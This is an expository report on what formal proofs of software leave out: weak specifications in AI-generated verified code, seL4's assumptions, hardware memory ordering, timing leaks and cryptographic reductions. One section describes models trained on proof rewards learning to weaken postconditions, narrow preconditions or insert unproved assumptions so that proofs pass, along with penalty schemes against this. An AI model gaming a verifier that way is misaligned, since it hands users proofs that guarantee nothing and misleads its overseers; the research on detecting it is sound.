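Wang and colleagues examined 7,081 generated programs whose proofs the Verus verifier had accepted, and put each program's specification through three checks. The first looked for conditions that are always true or always false, the second ran the specification on examples, and the third compared it logically with a reference specification. Only 42.3% of the specifications passed all three. The rest are not necessarily faulty, because more than half of the specifications with a warning failed only the logical comparison, and in those cases Verus may not have found a proof that the two specifications are equivalent.

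Completely empty specifications were rare. The check for trivial conditions flagged 104 of the 7,081, while checking against examples flagged 1,672. Most of the faulty specifications in this sample had real content but were incomplete or wrong, which is harder to spot than an empty specification.

Other methods produce specifications with almost no content. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another team's method, which writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and translates them into Python. They distinguish three ways verification can fail: the verifier may reject the proof, the proof may not refer to the specification, or the specification may not capture the requirement. On HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that used a definition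 from the specification.

The 1.9% makes the problem look slightly worse than it is, because a postcondition can be meaningful without using a separate definition. The share of accepted programs with no postcondition at all, 94.7%, is more telling. For these programs, Dafny had proved little more than that they were well formed and would terminate. The example program in the prompt had no postcondition either, and the model probably copied its form.

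### Why a reward for finished proofs can weaken the statement

A verifier checks whatever theorem it receives. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If the model is rewarded for accepted proofs and can change the specification, the easiest way to earn the reward may be to make the theorem easier to prove. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, list three ways to do this: weaken the postcondition until it is trivially true, narrow the precondition to exclude difficult inputs, or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof.

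A model can learn to write empty specifications without understanding that this is cheating. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that training may favour them because an empty specification that verifies can score higher than a serious attempt that does not. It therefore gives no reward for specifications such as "requires false" or "ensures true". Empty specifications can also contaminate training data. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in a synthetic collection of Verus programs had preconditions and postconditions that were always true.

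Ma and colleagues go further and fix the specification in advance. Let Ω be the weighted share of the required proof steps that a submission completes, from 0 to 1. Their score is

s = Ω − A − 3B + 2V

where A is 1 if the model altered the specification, B is 1 if it assumed something it should have proved, and V is 1 if the program verifies without either trick. Each is otherwise 0. An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1, while a proof of an altered specification scores at most 0 and a proof that relies on a forbidden assumption at most −2. Cheating therefore never beats an honest attempt.

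With this method, the share of unseen DafnyBench tasks for which the model could write and verify a program rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. But it needs a correct specification to start with. When a model writes the specification itself, a rule against trivial conditions catches "ensures true" but not "the result is zero or more".

Assumptions can also conceal weak specifications when no model is being trained. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), a case study of AI-assisted proofs in Verus, describes weakened specifications that went unnoticed because the proofs relied on assumed statements and unverified functions, and Verus still reported success.

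### Ways to check a specification

The most direct remedy is for people to read the specification, but this takes time and expertise. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a benchmark that took four experts about eight person-months to annotate. The benchmark includes statements whose faithfulness nobody can settle without more context. Experts also disagree. Three reviewers graded the Lean statement about matrices 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

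Running the specification on examples gives clearer answers. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a program that should find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or return −1 if the number is absent. They use four kinds of example, because each catches a different mistake:

| Example | The specification should | Mistake it catches |
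|---|---|---|
| Input: find 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Accept the input | Requiring every number to be larger than the one before |
| Input: find 2 in [3, 2, 3] | Reject the input | Forgetting that the list must be sorted |
| Output −1 when looking for 24 in the first list | Accept the output | Allowing only answers where the number is present |
| Output 3 when looking for 20 in the first list | Reject the output | Accepting any position of 20, not just the first |

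Verus specifications are logical formulas that do not normally run, so Agarwal and colleagues extended a tool that turns them into ordinary code. They then tested AI-written specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, on examples for each problem. Some examples came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. A specification counted as correct only if it gave the right result on every example.

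Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models succeeded on between 21.5% and 25.5%, although many of their specifications failed to compile. All six models are older than the two that did well on the textbook statements, so newer ones would probably score higher.

A model can solve a problem and still write a wrong specification for it. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems that it had specified incorrectly.

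Examples that a specification should reject are especially valuable. GPT-5.3 Codex's success rate would have been 76.6% if Agarwal and colleagues had used only examples that a specification should accept. For the sorting program, a tester can check, without writing any proof, whether the specification rejects the empty list and 1, 1, 1 as outputs for the input 3, 1, 2. A specification that accepts either is too weak.

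Checking a specification against examples of wrong outputs requires somebody to think of those examples. Wang and colleagues weakened the postconditions of 415 specifications, and their examples of wrong outputs exposed 334 of them. In most of the cases the examples missed, no example distinguished the weakened specification from the original. Asking a language model to judge the specification is easier but less reliable. GPT-5.3 Codex, judging its own work, approved 49 of 191 specifications that a concrete example had shown to be wrong.

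It also helps to prove that the conditions can be met, usually by giving one input that satisfies them all. Anyone who tried this for the theorem about 3ˣ = 5 would have noticed that no natural number works. But conditions that pass this check can still be too narrow. A sorting specification that applies only to lists with at most one item passes, even though a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies that specification.

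Logically comparing a generated specification with a trusted one covers every input, but the trusted specification may itself be wrong. Wang and colleagues screened the 762 reference specifications in their study, selected 61 for closer review, and found likely defects in 36. After they restored a missing guarantee in one of these, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed the comparison were equivalent to the corrected version.

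### What an independent expected output adds

An ordinary test of the finished program can expose a bad specification too. If a tester expects a sorting program to turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, the test will catch the program that returns an empty list, even if that program has been proved to meet its specification. The tester does not need to read the specification or know any logic.

Vempaty and colleagues have larger-scale evidence from a second system they built, which rejects any program whose proof does not refer to its specification. Of the programs it fully verified in Rust, 124 of 1,080 on one benchmark (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 on another (14.8%) failed tests that the system had not been given. Some failures may have other causes, such as the translation from Dafny to Rust or mistakes in the tests. Each failure still shows that the delivered program does not do what the tests require,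 which its proof had not revealed.

The expected outputs have to come from a source other than the specification. Wang and colleagues used their reference specifications to decide which outputs were wrong, so an output that a faulty reference accepts would never appear among their bad examples. The competition tests that Agarwal and colleagues used avoid this weakness because they existed before anyone wrote a formal specification. A model that misreads a request and then writes both the specification and the tests is likely to repeat its mistake in both.

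## What the model of the program and machine leaves out

Even when a specification matches exactly what people want, the proof may describe a different system from the one they run. Source code has no definite meaning until somebody defines the programming language. A compiler then turns the code into machine instructions, a runtime library supplies services such as memory, and an operating system handles the program's requests. A processor carries out the instructions alongside other devices and under particular settings. For each of these layers, a proof either includes a model or assumes the layer works correctly. The first proof about Java's absolute-value function used a wrong model of Java. The theorems about lean-zip assumed that Lean's runtime worked correctly, but it had a bug.

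### Models that describe a different program

A proof about source code needs a semantics, a formal definition of what every construct in the language does. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) warns that the semantics of C is ambiguous, so a compiler may give a program a different meaning from the one assumed in the proof. Python has no precise written definition. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) points out that in practice the behavior of the standard interpreter, CPython, defines the language.

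Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. For example, the copy of the function that counts the items in a range uses arithmetic that wraps around at 2⁶⁴, as the original does. By November 2026, the copies that had passed review covered 16% of CPython, and the work had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt memory.

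A looser translation is riskier. Tolmach and Klaus warn that a language model translating a program into a formal model may leave out an error path, and the proofs will not reveal the omission.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such models match real code. In this benchmark, an AI receives the source code of eleven systems and has to write a model of each in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. A TLA+ model consists of variables, the system's possible starting states, and actions that lead from one state to the next. The simplest of the eleven systems is an operating system lock with 213 lines of code, and the largest is the 5,360-line part of ZooKeeper that lets a group of servers elect a leader.

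To see whether a model conforms to the code, Cheng and colleagues add logging to the real system, run it, and check whether the model allows the steps in the log. The score is

conformance = n_c / n_t

where n_t is the number of different actions that the logging covers and n_c is the number that the model reproduces without an error. They also check the model's syntax, whether it runs, and whether it satisfies properties the system should have, such as that two threads never hold the same lock.

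In the 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 got full marks for the simple lock. Etcd, a database whose servers stay in agreement through a protocol called Raft, was harder. Cheng and colleagues tried four language models on it, each with two methods. Only two of the eight combinations, both with Claude Sonnet 4, produced a model of Etcd that ran well enough to get a conformance score, and the scores were 7.7% and 15.4%.

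The team later repeated the tests with newer language models and described the results for SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers. The latest leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on the required properties. In one early trial, Claude's model of Etcd passed the syntax check and ran, but it was essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper and contained very little about Etcd.

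Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper had mismatches of this kind. A real ZooKeeper server keeps one vote for each of the other servers, and a new vote overwrites the old one. The model put votes in a set and kept the old ones, so it could count votes that a real server would have discarded. It also ignored any message from a later election round, whereas real servers, in every election, advance their own round number and then process the message.

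If a model allows behaviour that the real system never shows, the usual result is a false alarm, because the proof has to cover situations that never arise. Leaving out behaviour that the real system does show is more dangerous, because a safety proof can then succeed without covering something the system does routinely.

The 46% is weak evidence of what the best tools can now do, because it comes from language models working without a coding agent's usual equipment. The team reports that agents such as Claude Code are already strong at this work, and that its own specialised agent, Specula, gets full conformance scores on all the current tasks. A blog review, also called *SysMoBench* (2026), adds that five of the benchmark's seven distributed systems are variations on agreement and leader election, a narrow sample.

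Even a full score is a test result, which shows that the model matched the runs in the log. In one trial, one of a lock's actions never occurred in those runs, so the model of that action could not be checked. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a translator that follows fixed rules, because correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it.

### What seL4 proves and what it assumes

seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. It has some of the most thorough proofs of any program in daily use, and its makers publish the assumptions behind those proofs. seL4 leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs, so it needs only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

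Its central theorem is functional correctness, which means that the specification allows everything the C code does. Other theorems show that the specification enforces three security properties. One application cannot change another's data without permission (integrity), learn its information without permission (confidentiality), or interfere with its access to resources (availability). Since the code does nothing that the specification forbids, these properties also hold for the code.

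According to Heiser, the first proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Lim and colleagues give 20 person-years, which probably includes reusable groundwork that Heiser leaves out. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. The effort rises with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification would take about four times the effort, which is a strong reason to keep the kernel small.

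The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the rest of the trusted base. On Arm processors, the proofs assume the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code, which programmers write directly as machine instructions, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They also assume that the hardware works as the model predicts and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.

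A network card or disk controller can often write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel. The proofs therefore assume that the machine has no device with this access, or that any such device writes only where it should. In practice, someone has to verify the device's driver.

Virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's memory, can also affect how the kernel reads its own memory. The team proved a list of conditions under which it does no harm, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the list is complete. As the Foundation puts it, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

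The faults found so far have been in the assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since the proof was finished in 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. As in the earlier table of bugs, this count excludes mistakes in the specification, but it is still impressive compared with the defects in unverified code. The Foundation runs hundreds of tests on every change, including some on verified code to check that the specification describes what the developers meant.

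A proof also covers only certain builds of the kernel. According to slides from the seL4 Foundation, there are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible kernels, as many as forty independent on-off settings would give. The table shows which proofs exist for the main processor families. It combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with newer announcements, and each "yes" applies only to particular configurations.

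| Processor | C code meets the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled kernel matches the C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No proof on the list |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2021 |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No proof on the list | No proof on the list |

The latest big result came in 2026, when the verification company Proofcraft finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm (AArch64), as *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced. A talk at the seL4 Summit (2026) explained that the security proofs had to cover virtual processors for the first time. All the current proofs are for a kernel that runs on a single processor core. Heiser expects the proofs for a version with stricter timing guarantees to be complete in 2027.

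These distinctions matter to anyone who chooses a kernel because it is "verified". The release notes for *seL4 13.0.0* describe a fault in unverified 64-bit Arm configurations that let a routine cache maintenance request crash the kernel. The proofs for the verified configurations still held, but they didn't cover the configurations with the fault. The sandbox in the July 2026 Hugging Face breach, the example from Kang and Kim, also differed from its designers' model.

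### Taking the compiler out of the trusted base

The original report on the kernel's verification, also called *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. That was a large assumption, because the team uses GCC, a compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. CompCert's makers dealt with the same problem by proving properties of the compiler itself. The seL4 team instead uses separate tools after GCC compiles the kernel, to prove that the resulting binary (the file of machine instructions) does what the proof assumed the C code does. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced the first such result for a 64-bit processor.

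In exchange, the trusted base gains the checking tools and a formal model of the processor's instructions. The Foundation concedes that two of those tools, Z3 and SONOLAR, give less assurance than Isabelle, which checks the rest of the proof.

Another way to keep compiler bugs from undermining a proof is to prove the property of the binary instead of the source code, as Anthropic and Theorem did for RISC-V and Zellic did for x86. Leip adds that this works for programs in any language, including hand-written machine code, and that machine instructions are simpler to model than a programming language.

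Proofs about x86 programs can still be complicated. Zellic's program uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux, which picks highly optimised routines to suit the processor. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the version glibc chose, compared with 14 in musl, the smaller library used in the RISC-V proofs. Zellic had to reason about the longer version to get through glibc's start-up, which runs before the program's own code.

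The theorem therefore assumes the same processor model as the team's development machine, default glibc settings, a Linux kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no interference from outside the program. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, and specifies how the run must end only if the program gets past that stage. The project was about six weeks old at the time, and later versions may well drop some of these conditions. For now, the theorem does not automatically apply when someone moves the program to a newer processor.

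The machine model can be a large part of what people have to trust to accept a proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-written proofs about the machine code of the messaging app Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on specifications and a processor model that together take up about 26,000 lines, more than twice the length of the seL4 microkernel. But the processor model is reusable, and anyone can test it by running the same instructions on the model and a real chip and comparing the results.

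### When memory does not update in order

The 123 libraries, Zellic's program and the verified seL4 kernel all run on one core or in one thread. A small experiment in *blitmus* (Mohan, 2026) shows why people who write proofs favor this restriction.

Two numbers in shared memory, x and y, start at 0. One processor core sets x to 1 and then reads y, while another sets y to 1 and then reads x. It seems impossible for both to read 0, and there is a short proof. If one core writes last, both numbers are already 1 when it reads, so it reads 1. If the cores write at the same time, both read 1.

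Mohan ran this 41 million times on each of two machines, and both cores read 0 in 46.3% of runs on the Arm machine and 4.1% on the x86 machine. This can happen because a core first puts its write in a private buffer, so its next read can take place before the other core sees the write. The proof assumed that a write reaches memory at once, so it fails in the same way as the one about Java's integers, though here the false assumption is about the hardware.

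Programmers can prevent this with a memory barrier, which makes a core's write visible before its next read. With barriers, Mohan never saw the strange result in 41 million runs. But some compilers for BPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, had turned one kind of barrier into an instruction that did nothing on several processor families. On Arm, a stress test failed in about one run in seven. Every functional test had passed. The BPF programs themselves were correct, so a proof about their source code would have succeeded too.

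### How a correct program can leak a secret

Timing is missing from most models by design. Suppose a program checks a password by comparing it with the stored one, letter by letter:

```
same(secret, guess):
    for each position i:
        if secret[i] != guess[i]: return false
    return true
```

A program can check a password by comparing it with a guess of the same length, one letter at a time, and returning false at the first wrong letter. This program meets the obvious specification, which is to return true exactly when the two are equal. But a guess with more correct letters at the start takes slightly longer to reject. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, yet someone who could measure the time perfectly would need at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, because they could find each letter separately. Real measurements are noisy, so the attack takes many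 more attempts, but the specification still permits the leak. A side channel is a route by which information escapes through timing or other physical behaviour instead of through the program's outputs.

The standard defence is constant-time code. Despite the name, such code may take longer for longer inputs. What matters is that its timing does not depend on secrets. Let L(P, p, s) be the list of instructions that program P runs and memory addresses it uses, given a public input p and a secret s. Then P is constant-time if

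∀p ∀s₁ ∀s₂ L(P, p, s₁) = L(P, p, s₂)

A constant-time comparison looks at every letter, whether or not it has already found a difference, and gives its answer at the end.

The formula compares two runs of the program. Functional correctness concerns the output of one run at a time, so no requirement on the output can express the constant-time property. A compiler proved only to preserve correct outputs could replace the constant-time comparison with the leaky one, since both always give the same answer. This is a good reason to check the constant-time property in the compiled program.

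*When is a Verified Program Secure*, a post from PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, notes that people have long verified cryptographic code as constant-time. Those proofs still depend on the hardware, because an instruction that takes the same time for all values on one processor may take varying time on another. If a processor multiplies small numbers faster than large ones, the leakage model L has to record the numbers as well.

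Speculative execution is harder to deal with. When a program reaches a branch, the processor often predicts which way it will go and carries on before the condition has been worked out. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other route. An ordinary model of the processor leaves out the discarded work, since it doesn't affect the program's results. But the discarded instructions may have brought data into a cache, a small, fast memory, and this can change how long later operations take. A program that never touches a secret on any run in the model may therefore briefly handle one on a real processor and leave a trace in the cache. The UW PLSE post describes proofs against such leaks as much less mature than constant-time proofs. One difficulty is that the leak can depend on what other programs are running on the same machine.

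seL4 was not exempt. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* shows that version 9.0.0 added protection on x86 against Spectre and Meltdown, two well-known attacks that exploit processors running ahead in this way. The attacks did not refute any seL4 theorem, but the kernel needed changes anyway.

The Foundation says that its confidentiality proof assumes the model contains every channel through which information can flow, and that this assumption is false. The proof covers data stored inside the kernel but not timing. The 2026 result for 64-bit Arm is therefore that one application cannot learn another's information without permission, except through timing. seL4 also has an analysis of the longest time its operations can take, but this does not rule out timing leaks, because an operation can always finish within its limit and still take longer for some secrets than for others. Heiser says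 that work on timing leaks is in progress.

### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that gaps like these made the idea of program verification a mistake. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (*Communications of the ACM*, 1988), he accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract objects like those of mathematics. But a running program is a physical process. We can check whether a machine behaves as the proof assumes only by observing it, and observation can support a claim about the physical world but never prove it. Fetzer concluded that a proof cannot guarantee, even in theory, what a running program will do.

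The article angered many computer scientists. Ten of them protested in a joint letter to the journal, complaining mainly that Fetzer had refuted something nobody in the field believed. The logician Jon Barwise answered more calmly in 1989 that every use of mathematics in the world has the same gap. An engineer's calculation is about an idealised bridge, but people do not conclude that engineers should stop calculating.

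Fetzer was right about the logic. The seL4 Foundation itself writes that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to check them by other means. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the theorem no longer applies. The Foundation adds that testing does not help against cosmic rays either. Testing also relies on assumptions about the physical world, because a test on one machine today is evidence about another machine tomorrow only if the two behave alike. Fetzer's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer tests to proofs.

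It also wrongly treats all gaps as equal. A proof that assumes the processor adds correctly leaves less to worry about than one that assumes an AI's summary of ZooKeeper is accurate. With seL4's proofs, users no longer have to trust some 10,000 lines of C, but they still have to trust roughly 1,500 lines of assembly and boot code, the hardware and the specification. For this reason, the Foundation says that "assumptions are not limitations or problems". That is fair as a description of the method, but the assumptions are a limitation, and quite possibly a problem, for someone whose system contains a network card with an unverified driver or who has to keep a key secret from another program on the same processor.

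## What proofs of cryptographic security assume about the attacker

Encryption software can produce the output its specification requires and still fail to stop an attacker. A proof that the software is secure therefore needs an attacker model, a formal list of what an attacker may see and do. The proof nearly always needs an unproved mathematical assumption too. Nobody has proved that the public-key encryption in everyday use is unbreakable, and anyone who did would also settle P versus NP, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Cryptographers instead prove that breaking a scheme would be about as hard as solving a problem that people have studied for years without finding a fast method.

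### How a reduction works

Cryptographers call such a proof a reduction. It shows how to use any program that breaks the scheme, whatever the program does internally, to solve the hard problem. If nobody can solve the problem in a reasonable time, nobody can have such a program either.

RSA signatures, for example, use a public number N, which is the product of two secret primes, and a public exponent e. Anyone can compute the remainder when xᵉ is divided by N, but recovering x from that remainder seems infeasible without the primes. To sign a message m, the signer applies a public scrambling function, called a hash function, to get a number H(m). The signer then uses the primes to find the signature s, for which sᵉ leaves remainder H(m) when divided by N, which anyone can check. A forger may ask for signatures on messages of their choice, and succeeds by producing a valid signature on any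 other message.

*The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1996) shows how to turn a forger into a program that inverts RSA. This program, called the reduction, receives a random number y and has to find the x for which xᵉ gives y. It runs the forger and answers its requests for hashes and signatures. For every message but one, it picks a random x and gives xᵉ as the hash, so it already knows the signature. For the remaining message, picked at random from the q in the forger's requests, it gives y as the hash. The forger cannot tell this message from the others. If the forger produces a valid signature on it, that signature is the x the reduction was looking for.

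The reduction picks the right message one time in q. Let ε_forge be the forger's chance of success, and ε_RSA the best chance anyone has of inverting RSA in about the same time. Then

ε_forge ≤ q × ε_RSA

The proof treats the hash function as a perfectly random table that the forger can look up only one entry at a time. No real hash function is like that. A real forger can study the function's code, which the attacker model does not allow for.

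### When the bound is loose

The factor q can make the guarantee much weaker than it sounds. A forger can compute hashes on their own computers, so q might be as large as 2⁶⁰. Suppose the chance of inverting RSA in the available time is at most 2⁻⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. The inequality then says only that the chance of a forgery is at most

2⁶⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻²⁰

This is about one in a million. To bring the bound back down to 2⁻⁸⁰, the signer needs a key so long that the chance of inverting RSA is 2⁻¹⁴⁰, and the longer key makes signing slower. Many people choose their keys as if the factor were 1, so they get a much weaker guarantee from the theorem than they think.

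A loose bound does not mean that an attack exists. Coron (2000), in *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash*, gave a tighter reduction for the same scheme, with a factor of about 2.7 times the number of signatures the forger obtains. With 2³⁰ signatures, the bound in the example falls to about one in 400 trillion. The scheme had not changed, so most of the earlier bound's looseness came from the proof.

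The limit that a standard proof for many users puts on an attacker's chance of success grows in proportion to the number of users, and sometimes the attacker's actual chance does too. *Another Look at Tightness* (Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar, 2011) considers many users who each have a secret key for authenticating messages. If they all authenticate the same message, an attacker can compare each guess at a key with every user's result. With 128-bit keys and 2⁸⁰ guesses, the chance of finding one particular user's key is 2⁻⁴⁸. With 2⁴⁰ users, the chance of finding at least one user's key is about 2⁻⁸, or one in 256.

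### Perfect encryption and real encryption

Reductions belong to the computational model, in which messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any program that runs within some time limit. The theorem gives an upper bound on the program's chance of success.

The symbolic model, which goes back to Dolev and Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), is much simpler. An encrypted message is a formula such as enc(m, k), and the attacker can do only what a short list of rules allows. A typical rule is

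from enc(m, k) and k, derive m

Without the key k, the attacker can store the encrypted message, send it to somebody else or put it inside another message, but learns nothing about the plaintext m. A proof shows that no sequence of these steps reveals the secret. Because this model has no probabilities, programs can search for attacks or proofs largely automatically, even for protocols with many messages.

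The drawback is that the symbolic model assumes perfect encryption. Some real methods encrypt by combining each bit of the message with a secret random bit, so flipping a bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the message. In the usual code for text, the characters 1 and 9 differ in a single bit, so someone who knows where the amount is in an encrypted payment order could change 100 to 900 without learning the key. The symbolic rules do not allow this attack unless someone adds a rule for it, but a computational proof has to account for it because its attacker may do anything to the bits.

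### Attacks on designs with published proofs

*Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) proposed a way for two computers to confirm each other's identity by exchanging fresh random numbers under public-key encryption. *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) analysed this method using a logic that covered only participants who follow the rules, and concluded, as expected, that each side can rely on the other's identity.

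*An Attack on the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Authentication Protocol* (Lowe, 1995) considers an attacker who is also a legitimate user of the network. If an honest user contacts this attacker, the attacker can impersonate that user to someone else. Adding a name to one of the messages prevents this. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 17 years, mainly because people had assumed the attacker was an outsider who controlled the network.

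This was a failure of the model. A proof checker would have accepted the 1989 derivation, which was correct for the participants it covered. A wider attacker model exposed the flaw and also made it possible to find by machine. In 1996 Lowe used FDR, a program that explores every state of a small model, to check the protocol against an insider attacker, and FDR found the attack. It found no attack on the repaired version, and Lowe proved by hand that this result extends from the small model to networks of any size.

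WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks for many years, had a better proof but a similar gap. A device joining a network first agrees on a fresh key with the access point in a handshake. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that the key stays secret and that each side knows who the other is. *On the Security of CTR + CBC-MAC* (Jonsson, 2002) had already proved that the encryption method used after the handshake is secure as long as a certain counter never repeats a value under one key.

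In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), better known as KRACK, Vanhoef and Piessens found that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset the counter. Counter values then repeated, and the attacker could read some of the traffic without learning the key. As Vanhoef and Piessens point out, this does not contradict the 2005 proof, which did not model when a device installs the key. The encryption proof also remained valid because it assumed that the counter would never repeat, but nobody had proved that the handshake ensured this. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in similar places, where proved code interacted with unproved code.

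A machine check of the 2005 proof would not have caught KRACK, but a fuller model could have. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) built a symbolic model that includes key installation and the counters in enough detail to detect KRACK. They used Tamarin, an automatic prover, to show that the patched protocol prevents the attack. They built the model after KRACK was discovered, so they knew what to look for.

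The WPA2 handshake kept the key secret even during the attack, and manufacturers could fix the problem with a software update, without changing the handshake's design. *Security Protocols in a Nutshell* (Toorani, 2016) is therefore too harsh for WPA2 when it calls security proofs useless if the model leaves out attacks that can happen in reality. But someone who wanted to know in 2016 whether others could read their Wi-Fi traffic would have wrongly concluded from the two proofs that others could not.

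The security proof for OCB2 was itself wrong. OCB2 is a method of authenticated encryption, which is meant to keep messages secret and reveal any tampering. Rogaway published it with the proof in *Efficient Instantiations of Tweakable Blockciphers and Refinements to Modes OCB and PMAC* (2004), and OCB2 became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Inoue and Minematsu found that an attacker could forge messages, and other cryptographers soon showed that an attacker could read messages too. The attacks work however strong the underlying cipher is, and the combined paper, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019), calls them very practical.

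The proof had two parts. The first showed that an internal component of OCB2 behaves like an ideal cipher as long as nobody uses it in certain forbidden ways. The second showed that OCB2 is secure if the component is ideal. But OCB2 itself sometimes uses the component in one of the forbidden ways, so the first part does not apply to OCB2. The published theorem was false even within its own attacker model.

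A proof assistant would have caught this error, which cryptographers overlooked for 14 years. It lets people apply a theorem only after they have proved that its conditions hold, and here they don't. Ordinary tests would have missed the error because OCB2 encrypts and decrypts every message correctly.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had been warning about such problems since 2004, when they released *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They dislike the term "provable security" because "proof" suggests a certainty that no reduction can give. They also complain that hardly anyone checks long proofs carefully. One of their examples is OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. It was published with a proof in 1994 and was widely used by the time Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof in 2001. Others soon found a new proof for OAEP with RSA,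 but its bound was much looser.

They also criticize loose bounds. They put recommended settings into the security theorem for a well-known random number generator and found that it guaranteed security only against attackers who compute for far less than a single step. The theorem is true, but at those settings it guarantees nothing against a real attacker.

Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory, wrote in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that it felt "ridiculous" to have to answer the criticism, and argued that it rests on philosophical mistakes and a misunderstanding of what theoretical research had achieved. Damgård was more conciliatory in *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007), and thought that both theorists and practitioners often overlook or misread what a security result means in practice.

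There is a good case for reductions even if one accepts most of the complaints. A reduction requires a definition of "secure", and that alone has exposed many weak designs. Reductions also identify which problems cryptographers should study. Thousands of products can depend on the difficulty of inverting RSA, and it is far better for experts to attack that one problem for decades than to examine every product separately. Koblitz and Menezes do not show that schemes without a reduction do any better. Their complaint about the name "provable security" seems to me only partly right, because the name misleads customers but does little harm among specialists.

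There was less disagreement about errors in proofs than the tone of the debate suggests. In 2004, the year Rogaway published OCB2, he and Bellare wrote that the field might be "approaching a crisis of rigor" because many proofs had become practically impossible to verify. They proposed writing proofs in a more uniform style, and others proposed having computers check them. A computer check would catch the kind of error that undid OCB2, but it would not fix a loose bound, which is a correct statement, or an attacker model that leaves out insiders.

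### What the Signal theorems cover

The largest machine-checked proof about a cryptographic protocol so far is about Signal. Earlier studies had examined Signal's design. *A formal security analysis of the Signal messaging protocol*, for example, extracted an abstract protocol from the program and analysed that. In November 2026, Chaudhuri and colleagues published proofs about the machine code of libsignal, Signal's own implementation. They describe these as the first to connect protocol-level security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Researchers had previously verified implementations of other protocols, such as miTLS for secure web connections, but they had written those implementations for the purpose.

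The theorems are about one file. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes it as a small command-line program that is linked with libsignal, sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, puts the code covered at about 560 kilobytes, or 140,000 instructions for 64-bit Arm processors. The proof averages about 46 lines per instruction, somewhat more than Claude needed for the typical fuzz harness.

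Signal's phone apps are different programs. According to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), the researchers expect the results to carry over if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. That is plausible, but Lim and colleagues warned about the same inference from a harness to other programs. WhatsApp also uses the Signal protocol, but the proofs do not cover its software. Antipov mentions a separate 2026 study that found differences between libsignal and the implementation in WhatsApp's web version.

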